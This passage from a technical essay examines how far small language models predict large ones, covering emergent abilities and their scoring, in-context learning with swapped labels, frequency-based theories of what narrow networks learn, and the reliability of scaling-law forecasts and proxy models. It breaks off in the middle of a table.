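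There is also evidence that large models remain sensitive to structure. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) found that pretrained models use different components for grammars based on phrases and grammars based on word positions. The components for phrase-based grammars were active even with nonsense words, so they do not depend on meaning. This also counts against the claim by Chomsky and his co-authors that such programs are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible".

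### Whether a better learner explains the narrowing

A simpler explanation is that a more capable learner can learn more of everything. Luo, Xu and colleagues proved that, for a perfect learner, a fixed reordering of the tokens would not change perplexity. The probability of "red wine" is the probability of "red" in first place multiplied by the probability that "wine" follows it. It is also the probability of "wine" in second place multiplied by the probability that "red" precedes it. The same is true of longer texts.

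The gap for a reversible language therefore measures how far a model falls short of perfect prediction, and it should shrink as models improve, whether or not they rely more on meaning. A random shuffle adds uncertainty that no learner can remove, so its gap should remain. Jia and colleagues found this pattern. One reason larger models come closer to perfect prediction may be their spare capacity for rare patterns.

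A model that learns more of every kind of pattern can still understand English well. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers with the letters in reverse order. These models had higher perplexity than models trained on normal text, but were just as good at telling real abstracts from versions with altered results. The 774-million-parameter model did better than human experts. The researchers concluded that language models are general pattern learners and poor models of human cognition, but they rejected the label "stochastic parrots".

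The part of the GPT-2 refutation that holds up best is the narrow point that a transformer does not automatically learn every language with equal ease. Severe shuffles are still harder for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The refutation does not extend to large pretrained models when the changes are mild, such as reversals or displaced markers. There, the gap is 1% to 3%, which is close to the "equal facility" that Chomsky and his co-authors described. This gives their claim some support as a description of what such models can learn, but it does not support their explanation that the programs have no limits by design, because these models had already learned vast amounts of human language.

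In a later commentary, *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) treat learning a language as a matter of degree and use models to find out which biases favour human languages. A test of scale based on this approach would train models of several sizes from scratch on the same text, include Hunter's phrase-based control, and compare how much text each model needs as well as its final perplexity.

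## What larger models learn that smaller ones do not

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted rearranged English better than GPT-2 did, and the simplest explanation was that a more capable model learns more of everything. Extra parameters might make a model slightly better at everything it already does, in which case a small model would be a rough but fair guide to a large one. But they might instead let a model learn things that a small one never learns, and then the small model's failures would be poor evidence about the large one.

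### Abilities that appear above a certain size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. As model size increases, scores stay near chance and then rise sharply. The paper lists dozens of cases.

| Ability | Model family | Parameters at which it appeared |
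|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers better by writing out the steps, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
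| Answering questions that invite common misconceptions | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

Accuracy on some tasks rose steeply with model size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

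GPT-3 did no better than chance on the task in the last row of the table, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its design or its training to predict text from left to right. But PaLM, a Google model with the same basic design and training, beat chance at 540 billion parameters, so one large model's failure at a task does not show that language models in general cannot do it.

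Wei and colleagues did not think an ability appears at a fixed model size. They expected that better training data could make it appear in smaller models, and they suspected that some jumps in performance came partly from the way researchers score answers.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed that suspicion into a general explanation. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

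| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens expected in ten | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

As models grow, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. The blogger janus had used the same arithmetic for tasks with many steps. A short test exaggerates the effect, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions. Errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but assuming that they are fits the published curves fairly well.

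*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argues that some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of how researchers measure them. When the researchers tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers showed performance improving smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. More than 92% of the abilities labelled emergent in the BIG-Bench collection appeared under just two measures: exact match, and a multiple-choice score that gives full marks if the right option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. When the researchers scored the probabilities themselves, LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

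*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general argument that a quantity rising smoothly with size appears to jump if the test records only whether it has passed a threshold. That explains a jump on a single question. For the score on a whole test to jump, many of its questions have to cross the threshold at about the same size, so this explanation needs more assumptions than the one for ten-token answers.

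Even if every jump came from the scoring, small and large models would still differ in what they can usefully do. Schaeffer and colleagues challenged only the claim that the difference arises suddenly and unpredictably.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Berti and colleagues think the sceptics overstated their case. If a model answers 2724 instead of 9724, a count of wrong tokens shows only one error, although the answer is off by 7,000. The sceptics' threshold for calling a rise emergent was also very strict. They required the full range of scores to be more than 100 times the typical change from one model size to the next. In a family of models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range would be only 8.5 times the typical change.

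Some jumps also appear with smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models of 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters through training. On two multiple-choice tests, the probability of the right answer began to rise only after the model's general prediction error had fallen below a certain level. Prediction error predicted test performance largely regardless of model size, so a smaller model that reached that level would be expected to have the ability too. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures changed abruptly together in small transformers, so abrupt change is not unique to large models.

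In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation, that training runs near the threshold succeed or fail by luck. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size, trained on the same data from different random starting points, fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that could not. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Someone who trained only one model at each size might see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on which runs succeeded. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure, so they were not an artifact of the scoring.

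They found the same split in a more realistic setting. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models, then trained them further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When 5% of the data were questions, most runs of the half-billion-parameter model could not answer in the right format. At 10% only some runs could, and above 20% they all could. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so consistently at 10%. More examples of the task therefore had much the same effect as more parameters.

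Berti and colleagues describe similar results by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up less than a certain share of the text, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. There was also a threshold in model size, and both thresholds appeared in prediction error, a continuous measure. Sun and Wang compared thousands of models on twelve tests and found only gradual changes. But they pooled models with very different training, and averaging over such models would smooth out jumps that occur at different sizes.

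Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that researchers should judge emergence by changes inside the network rather than by the shape of the curve. As Berti and colleagues summarise their view, an ability is emergent only if the network has reorganised itself so that a simpler internal mechanism explains the behaviour. Researchers have tested very few of the abilities on the original list against that standard.

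Scoring explains many of the jumps reported in 2022, but probably not all of them. Any real threshold depends on the training data as well as the number of parameters.

### Following examples against the meaning of words

One of the best-known claims of emergence concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models 16 examples of each class, such as positive and negative film reviews, with the labels swapped. A model that follows the examples should call a positive review negative, while one that relies on the usual meaning of "negative" should still call it positive. They marked the answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50% meant that the model was following the examples.

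OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels but only 22.5% with every label swapped. PaLM models scored as low as 31% with swapped labels. The accuracy of small models hardly changed and often stayed above chance. A second experiment used the meaningless words "foo" and "bar" as labels, which lowered the accuracy of small models much more than that of large ones. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance at 8 billion and 62 billion parameters but well above it at 540 billion.

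The comparison is cleanest for PaLM, because its three sizes had the same training data. The role of size is less clear for other models. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, and the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to about chance when every label was swapped. Jerry Wei and colleagues classed GPT-3 with the small models because it behaved like them, which makes their claim about size partly circular.

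Further training also has a large effect. Google trained a version of PaLM, called Flan-PaLM, to follow instructions, and none of its three sizes scored below chance on swapped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports the opposite effect from training on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols. At every size, models trained this way followed swapped labels much better than instruction-tuned models did, although their training included no swapped labels.

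Later tests of small models disagree. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with 1.2 billion and 1.3 billion parameters learned swapped labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech, though neither is an ordinary transformer. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes from an "override rate" of zero that small models cannot flip their labels. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which no answer can do when there are only two labels. A more informative result is that about 52% of answers on two sentiment tests matched the swapped labels. The examples had weakened the models' usual reading of the labels without replacing it, as in GPT-3.

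Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how in-context learning works in three models with 3 billion to 4 billion parameters. In one prompt, "foo" follows pleasant sentences and "bar" follows unpleasant ones. About 20 attention heads in the middle layers record, at each label, which kind of sentence came before it. When the model reaches a new sentence, about 90 heads in the upper layers attend to the labels whose record matches that sentence and copy them into the prediction. Gao and Gao tested this by replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite kind and keeping its label. This typically reduced the odds of the original answer by a factor of about 18, while a different sentence of the same kind changed them by only 8%.

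In one model family, the same parts were present at every size from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. As size increased, the influence of the examples grew faster than that of the labels' ordinary meaning. So a small model that ignores swapped labels may already have a circuit for reading them that is too weak to determine the answer. This fits the de-noising thesis better than the idea that larger models gain a new ability.

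### What unlimited training data cannot fix

Flipped labels may be a case in which size strengthens something that small models already have. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that there are also things a small model will not learn from a given mixture of data, however long it trains. They start from a formula that researchers use to describe how prediction error falls with scale:

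*L*(*N*, *D*) = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text. *L*₀ is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. *A*, *B*, α and β are positive constants that researchers fit to training runs.

With unlimited data the last term disappears, but *A*/*N*ᵅ remains, and only more parameters can reduce it. Huang and colleagues give α as about 0.46 and β as about 0.51. If developers divide their computation between parameters and data to minimise error, the last term is α/β, or about 0.9, times the middle one. A larger model trained this way on limited data then has an avoidable error of 1.9 × *A*/*N*ᵅ. A smaller model with *n* parameters and unlimited data has an avoidable error of *A*/*n*ᵅ. The larger model has the lower error if (*N*/*n*)⁰·⁴⁶ is greater than 1.9, which requires it to be about four times as large.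 Other estimates of the exponents would change that multiple, but a large enough model would still have the lower error.

However, the formula describes an average, so the smaller model's extra error could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere rather than from failing to learn some tasks at all. The formula may also fail for extreme amounts of data, and Huang and colleagues treat it as motivation for their theory rather than proof of it.

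### Which features a narrow network keeps

To find out what the smaller model misses, Huang and colleagues analysed simple networks that learn several tasks at once. The input is a long list of random numbers, and each task is to recover certain combinations of them, which are the task's features. The network first compresses the input into a few numbers that all the tasks share. Its width is how many of these numbers it can use. A separate output stage for each task then works from them.

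Each feature has a strength, which is how much of the task's answer depends on it. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the training data and a rare one makes up 5%. Each task has features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.2375, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05. The table shows which feature each extra unit of width adds and how much of each task's error remains.

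| Width | Feature added | Utility | Error left, common task | Error left, rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 | 39% | 100% |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.2375 | 24% | 100% |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.106 | 17% | 100% |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.059 | 13% | 100% |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 | 13% | 39% |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.038 | 11% | 39% |

A network of width four learns most of the common task but none of the rare one. At width five, error on the rare task drops by 61 percentage points. This drop looks like an emergent ability, and it appears in a continuous measure.

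Yet the rare task is no harder than the common one. A network of width one would learn the rare task's first feature if trained on that task alone. If the rare task made up 15% of the data instead of 5%, its first feature would have a utility of 0.15, and a network would first learn it at width three. Complexity also matters, because a task whose strength is spread over many weak features needs more width than an equally frequent task with a few strong ones.

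Networks trained on 32 such tasks followed the predicted order closely. The tasks a network had not learned after 100,000 training steps were still unlearned after a million.

### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking describes the result of training. Huang and colleagues also explain why a narrow network doesn't gradually learn the rare task from occasional examples.

Consider a single neuron that can point toward the common task's feature or the rare task's feature. Each example of the rare task turns it slightly toward the rare feature, and each example of the common task turns it back. Near the common feature, the angle that remains after *G* common examples is roughly

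θ(*G*) = θ(0) × e^(−2η*G*)

where η is the size of a training step. If η is 0.01, the neuron keeps 67% of its turn after 20 common examples and 2% after 200. By the time another rare example arrives, it has to start almost from the beginning.

A wider network avoids this because it can learn the common tasks well. A task changes a network only to the extent that the network still gets it wrong, so further training on the common tasks makes only small changes and leaves the rare task's features intact. The network can then add to those features each time the rare task appears. The theory thus gives a mechanism for Queloz and Beckmann's suggestion that larger models have spare capacity for rare tasks.

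In one test, Huang and colleagues withheld examples of a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied them all at once, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks forgot what they had learned from each group of examples before the next arrived, while wide networks kept much of it and built on it.

### The test on OLMo models

Huang and colleagues then trained language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, using the design of the open OLMo family. The models differed mainly in width and trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The researchers inserted examples of two invented tasks into this text.

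Both tasks used 100 random words, each with a secret value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two of the words and had to predict a third that indicated whether the first had the lower value. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" meant that "address" had the lower value. The other task was addition modulo 100. The researchers kept half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so memorising the training pairs would not be enough. The frequency of task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch of training text to one every ten batches.

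Only the larger models learned the rare versions of the tasks, and they also got the unseen pairs right. Grokking, the delayed generalisation found in the small arithmetic networks, appeared on modular addition only in larger models that saw the task often. The models learned less when the researchers left longer gaps between examples but kept the overall frequency constant.

Whether smaller models learned the comparison task slowly or failed to learn it depended on how many examples of it each batch contained. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes were about equally good at the task at any given level of general prediction error, but the smaller ones needed more text to reach that level. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another, while their general prediction error kept falling.

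The models' internals also fitted the theory. The largest model stored the order of the 100 words along a single direction in its first layer, and changing its activity along that direction changed its answer correctly 96% of the time. Larger models represented this order more clearly and contained more of the circular components used in modular addition. The researchers also measured how far training on ordinary text pushed the relevant neurons along the direction that mattered for the comparison task. On a scale where 1 is complete alignment, the average was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model and less than 0.0001 in the 1-billion-parameter one. Random directions overlap less in a larger space, which accounts for some of this difference, but the extra room is also part of the proposed explanation.

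Huang and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. They used two artificial tasks, varied only frequency in the language models, and tested no model larger than 4 billion parameters. The language models trained for about 50,000 steps, so the claim about unlimited training rests on the formula and the simple networks. Larger models may also learn more for other reasons, such as being able to represent more complicated procedures.

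### Factual knowledge and linguistic competence

If frequency decides what a small model learns, size should matter more for facts than for grammar, because nearly every sentence in the training text contains examples of grammar, while many facts appear in only a few documents. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) compared 23 models ranging from 135 million to 32 billion parameters. They measured linguistic competence with tests of word meaning, grammar and the relations between sentences, and factual knowledge with questions the models had to answer from memory.

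A tenfold increase in parameters raised the knowledge score by about 0.14 and the linguistic score by about 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Size accounted for about 80% of the variation in knowledge but only about half in linguistic competence. The pattern is uneven, as two model families show.

| Model | Linguistic competence | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.69 | 0.42 |
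| OLMo 2, 13B | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 2, 32B | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 0.77 | 0.43 |

OLMo 2 fits the prediction well. In Qwen2.5, knowledge grew faster up to 3 billion parameters, but linguistic competence grew faster after that.

The two scales also have different baselines. Most linguistic questions have two options, so guessing scores nearly 0.5, whereas it scores almost nothing on open questions about facts. If the linguistic scale ran from chance to perfect, its slope would roughly double, and much of the difference would disappear. The results are in the direction Huang and colleagues' theory predicts, but they do not establish that knowledge grows twice as fast.

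### Small models trained on simpler text

The theory also implies that a small model should do better if its training text contains less to learn. Eldan and Li (2023) showed that small models could write coherent English after training on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4. In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) used text written by people. They took a list of about 21,000 words from conversations between parents and children, and kept passages from the web and books with at most 1.5% of their words outside that list. They then trained a 165-million-parameter model on 22 billion tokens of this text.

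They compared it with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on eight tests, with no examples in the prompt. They used both the standard tests and simplified versions that contained only questions with words from the list.

| Test | Simplified-text model, 165 million | Pythia, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard versions, average | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Simplified versions, average | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Choosing a cause or effect, simplified | 0.83 | 0.68 |
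| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), simplified | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Other six tests, simplified, average | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Within its limited vocabulary, the small model slightly outperformed Pythia, a model six times its size, but the lead came entirely from two tests. Pythia was ahead on average across the other six, including the grammar test, where it scored 0.83 and the small model scored 0.76.

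The small model also did not learn to use examples in its prompt. On seven of the simplified tests, its average score fell from 0.62 with no examples to 0.54 with four. Muckatira and colleagues conclude that this ability probably requires a larger model even when the language is simple. Simplifying the text therefore allowed a smaller model to gain only some abilities.

### When a small model's failure comes from rare data

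To find out whether a small model failed because examples were rare, researchers can train another model of the same size on text that contains more examples of the task. If the second model succeeds, the first failed because of its data mixture, and its failure is not evidence that models of that size, or language models in general, cannot do the task.

This may apply to the smaller Chinchilla models that could not pick the right letter in multiple-choice questions. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that such questions were too rare in the training text. Zhao and colleagues' experiment gives some support to this, since adding questions to the data helped the half-billion-parameter Qwen in much the same way as adding parameters did.

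If the second model fails despite plenty of examples, the cause may be its size or shape. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, one-layer transformers never generalised to longer numbers, however wide they were, but deeper ones did.

A failure supports a claim about language models in general only if it persists at many sizes and with plenty of relevant data. The reversal curse comes closest to meeting this standard, because it persisted at every size of GPT-3 tested, even after training on many wordings of each fact. But the claim applies just to models that have seen the facts in only one order.

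Small models are therefore a better guide to larger ones for abilities needed for almost any text, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, than for topics that the training text rarely covers. If a small model cannot diagnose a rare disease, the first thing to check is how often the disease appears in its training text.

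## Predicting large training runs from small ones

Small models have proved much more useful for forecasting a larger model's average prediction error over a big collection of text than for forecasting what it will know about a rare disease, which they predict poorly. Developers rely on forecasts of average error because they can afford hundreds of small training runs but only one very large one. Each forecast assumes that a trend across the small runs will continue, and developers can check this once they have trained the large model.

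### Fitting a curve to small runs

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its scale. The most common one, which Huang and colleagues started from, has a floor and two terms that shrink as parameters and training text increase.

Developers first choose a recipe for setting a model's shape and training settings at any size. They use it to train a series of small models and measure each model's loss on text held back from training. They then find the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses, and enter the larger model's planned scale to get a forecast.

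The calculation is easier to follow in the version that *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives for computation alone:

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *A*/*C*ᵅ

*C* is the amount of computation, *L*₀ is the floor, and *A* and α are constants. Suppose three runs, each with 100 times the computation of the one before, have losses of 3.6, 2.8 and 2.4. The first hundredfold increase lowered the loss by 0.8 and the next by 0.4. According to the formula, the gains keep halving, so another hundredfold increase should bring the loss to 2.2, and no amount of computation will bring it below *L*₀, which is 2.0 here.

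If the middle run had come out at 2.82 instead of 2.80, the forecast for the next run would drop only from 2.20 to 2.17, but the floor would drop from 2.0 to 1.91. Small measurement errors therefore matter more the further the curve extends beyond the measured runs.

The Marin team, which trains open models, forecast the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, the largest in its Delphi series. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the team registered the forecast in advance, that it came within 0.2% of the actual loss, and that it used 300 times less computation than the run itself. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several forecasting methods on seven of the larger Delphi runs. The team's forecasts were off by an average of 0.018 in loss, or about 2% in perplexity. The standard formula, fitted to the small runs in the usual way, was off by 0.149, or about 16% in perplexity.

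### Several curves through the same points

The fitting is a weak point. The standard formula has five constants, and the usual program for finding them starts from a grid of guesses, improves each one in small steps and returns the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) point out in *Ambiguous Fits* that the program may miss the best fit and gives no warning if very different constants fit almost as well.

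One study took four published series of small runs and looked for other curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard program returned. It then extended these curves to 300 times the computation of the largest run. Depending on the series, the highest and lowest curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach a given loss. Part of this range comes from poor searching, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. Better searching would not remove all of it, because in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

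The choice of small runs can make this worse. Many developers train every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, often about 20. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show why this is risky in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. The two shrinking terms usually have similar exponents, so if parameters and text always grow in proportion, the terms shrink at similar rates. The runs then determine the sum of the terms but not how much each contributes. Fits that divide the sum differently can give the same predictions for every run in the series but different predictions for a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter.

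Delphi's success is therefore good evidence for Marin's recipe and weaker evidence that another team's curve would hold over the same distance.

### Why small models need more tuning

Surveys of the field have found scaling laws unreliable when they are based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces most of this unreliability to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. These include the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and the batch size, the amount of text used in each step.

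Researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked them at 67 million and 134 million, and tested them at 268 million. At each size they tried random combinations of settings and kept the best results. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were too noisy to fit one reliably, and with 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly. Extrapolation became accurate only with 256. The choice of which parameters to count, long a subject of debate, made little difference. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of training cut the squared error at the test size by 98%, though a recognisable law appeared without it.

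Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of finding a combination that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A light search makes small models look worse than they are by an unpredictable amount, which distorts the curve. A small model may also fail at a task simply because it was trained with the wrong learning rate, which is another reason to be wary of concluding from its failure that language models in general can't do the task.

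Extrapolation remains statistically limited even after tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but had very different floors, the values at which they level off. Far from the data, comparing two model designs amounts to comparing their floors, which the small runs barely determine.

### Where to put the normalisation layers

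Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on a question with a known answer, which is where to put a transformer's normalisation layers. These layers rescale the model's internal activity to keep the numbers in a workable range. The original 2017 design normalises after adding each block's output to the running total (post-norm), while a later design normalises the input to each block (pre-norm). Researchers needed nearly three years and a theoretical analysis to settle on pre-norm, partly because its advantage is clearest in deep models, which are expensive to train.

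The team trained 1,151 post-norm models and 384 pre-norm ones, at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, computation grows with the square of model size, so one run at a billion parameters takes as much computation as 65,536 runs at 4 million. By that measure, the whole experiment took about as much computation as five runs at a billion parameters.

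Lourie and colleagues found that post-norm was harder to tune throughout and that pre-norm scaled better over the sizes they tested. The extrapolation was less clear, because post-norm overtook pre-norm at some larger size if each design had its own floor, but not if they shared one. They chose pre-norm because they gave more weight to the results near the data and to the difficulty of tuning post-norm. That is a sensible way to decide, but they knew the right answer, and an open question would be a harder test.

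### A learning-rate rule outside its range

Rules for choosing the settings also have a limited range. Step Law, which Houyi Li and colleagues published in 2025, predicts the best learning rate and batch size from the number of parameters and training tokens. They fitted it to models with 59 million to 1 billion parameters. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) tested it below that range, with 815 runs on models of 0.25 million to 2 million parameters.

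| Setting | Step Law (59 million to 1 billion parameters) | New fit (0.25 million to 2 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Best learning rate | 1.79 × *N*⁻⁰·⁷¹³ × *D*⁰·³⁰⁷ | 0.0985 × *N*⁻⁰·⁵⁰⁸ × *D*⁰·²³⁸ |
| Best batch size, in tokens | 0.58 × *D*⁰·⁵⁷¹ | 0.00036 × *D*⁰·⁹³¹ |

The rule had the same form in both ranges. For example, the best batch size depended on the amount of text and not on the number of parameters. But the constants changed, and Step Law's learning rates were 2.4 to 6.6 times too high for the small models.

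If a developer extends the new small-model fit to a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, it gives a learning rate about three-quarters of Step Law's, which is fairly close, but a batch size about three times as large. Model size may not be the only reason for the difference. Romanyukov and colleagues trained the small models on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, about a twenty-fifth of the usual number, and used a single random seed. They did not fit the rule to any models between 2 million and 59 million parameters, so it is unclear where the constants change.

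### Choosing training data

Developers also use small models to choose training text for a large one. For this they need to know only whether a change in the data affects both models similarly, not what loss the large model will reach. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether it does, using ten training collections. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and automatic methods selected the other four. They trained models of several sizes on each collection and measured the models' losses on six sets of test text. They then checked whether the collections that gave a small model a low loss also gave a 760-million-parameter model a low loss.

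With proxy models of 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less computation than the large one, the losses correlated closely on most of the tests. At 40 million parameters and 370 times less computation, the correlation broke down on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, but remained high on the other four. So the smallest usable proxy depends on the test. Even on two multiple-choice tests where small models did no better than guessing, their losses still tracked those of the large model.

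The result depends on how the proxies are trained. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight increase in the learning rate could reverse a small model's ranking of two versions of the same web collection, one with more of its duplicates removed. A training step changes the test loss by one amount proportional to the learning rate and another proportional to its square. The first depends on how well the training text moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the test loss. The second depends on the curvature of the loss, and at ordinary learning rates it can be large enough to reverse the ranking.

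Wang and colleagues therefore trained the proxies at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. The proxies perform worse when trained this way, but they better predict how data recipes will rank on larger models. Across 23 data recipes, the rankings from a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters correlated above 0.95 with those from 1-billion-parameter Pythia models tuned separately for each recipe.

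These correlations and the influence-function results, in which the most influential passages shared strings with the output in small models and themes with it in larger ones, can both hold because the studies measure different things. Khaddaj and colleagues measured how a whole collection affects average loss on a test, while Grosse and colleagues ranked single passages by their effect on a single output. Suppose that adding chemistry textbooks helps both a small and a large model on a chemistry test. The small model might improve because it learns which words chemists use together, and the large one because it learns which substances react. The two losses could fall together even if different passages were responsible.

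The studies also cover different model sizes. The largest language model Khaddaj and colleagues used was slightly smaller than the smallest one in the influence study. Khaddaj and colleagues did compare individual training examples in image classifiers, and found that the most helpful pictures largely overlapped across sizes. No one has tested whether the same is true of passages in language models of these sizes.

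### From loss to test scores

Forecasting what a model can do is harder than forecasting its loss. Marin notes that Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations score near chance on standard tests, even though the probabilities they assign to the right answers improve smoothly. The test scores of these small models therefore show no trend from which to predict the scores of larger ones.

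van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving the models help. They might put the beginning of a worked solution in the prompt, or the whole solution with some of its words hidden. For their best Delphi forecast, they added the next-token scores of a stronger model, which had the solution in its prompt, to those of the model under test. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as more scale. The researchers could therefore fit one curve to both and read off the score of a large model with no help.

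The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. The hinted forecast came within 3 percentage points of that score, using only models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was off by 13 points. Hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families, on GSM8K and two harder tests.

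This is an advance for tests with known answers, but the method needs either a worked solution to every problem or a stronger model that can already solve it. The method also forecasts the large model's score without showing how the model will reach it.

### Predicting what people choose

Models that score similarly on familiar tasks can also differ on new ones. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned 14 models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters to predict what people choose in psychology experiments, such as which of two gambles they take. They used the same data as an earlier model, Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments.

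For new participants in the same experiments, model size hardly mattered. Fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model could match the reproduction of Centaur when it had as many added parameters as Centaur, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model could match it with four times as many.

They then tested the models on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in size reduced prediction error in each case.

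| Model family | Same experiments, new participants | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
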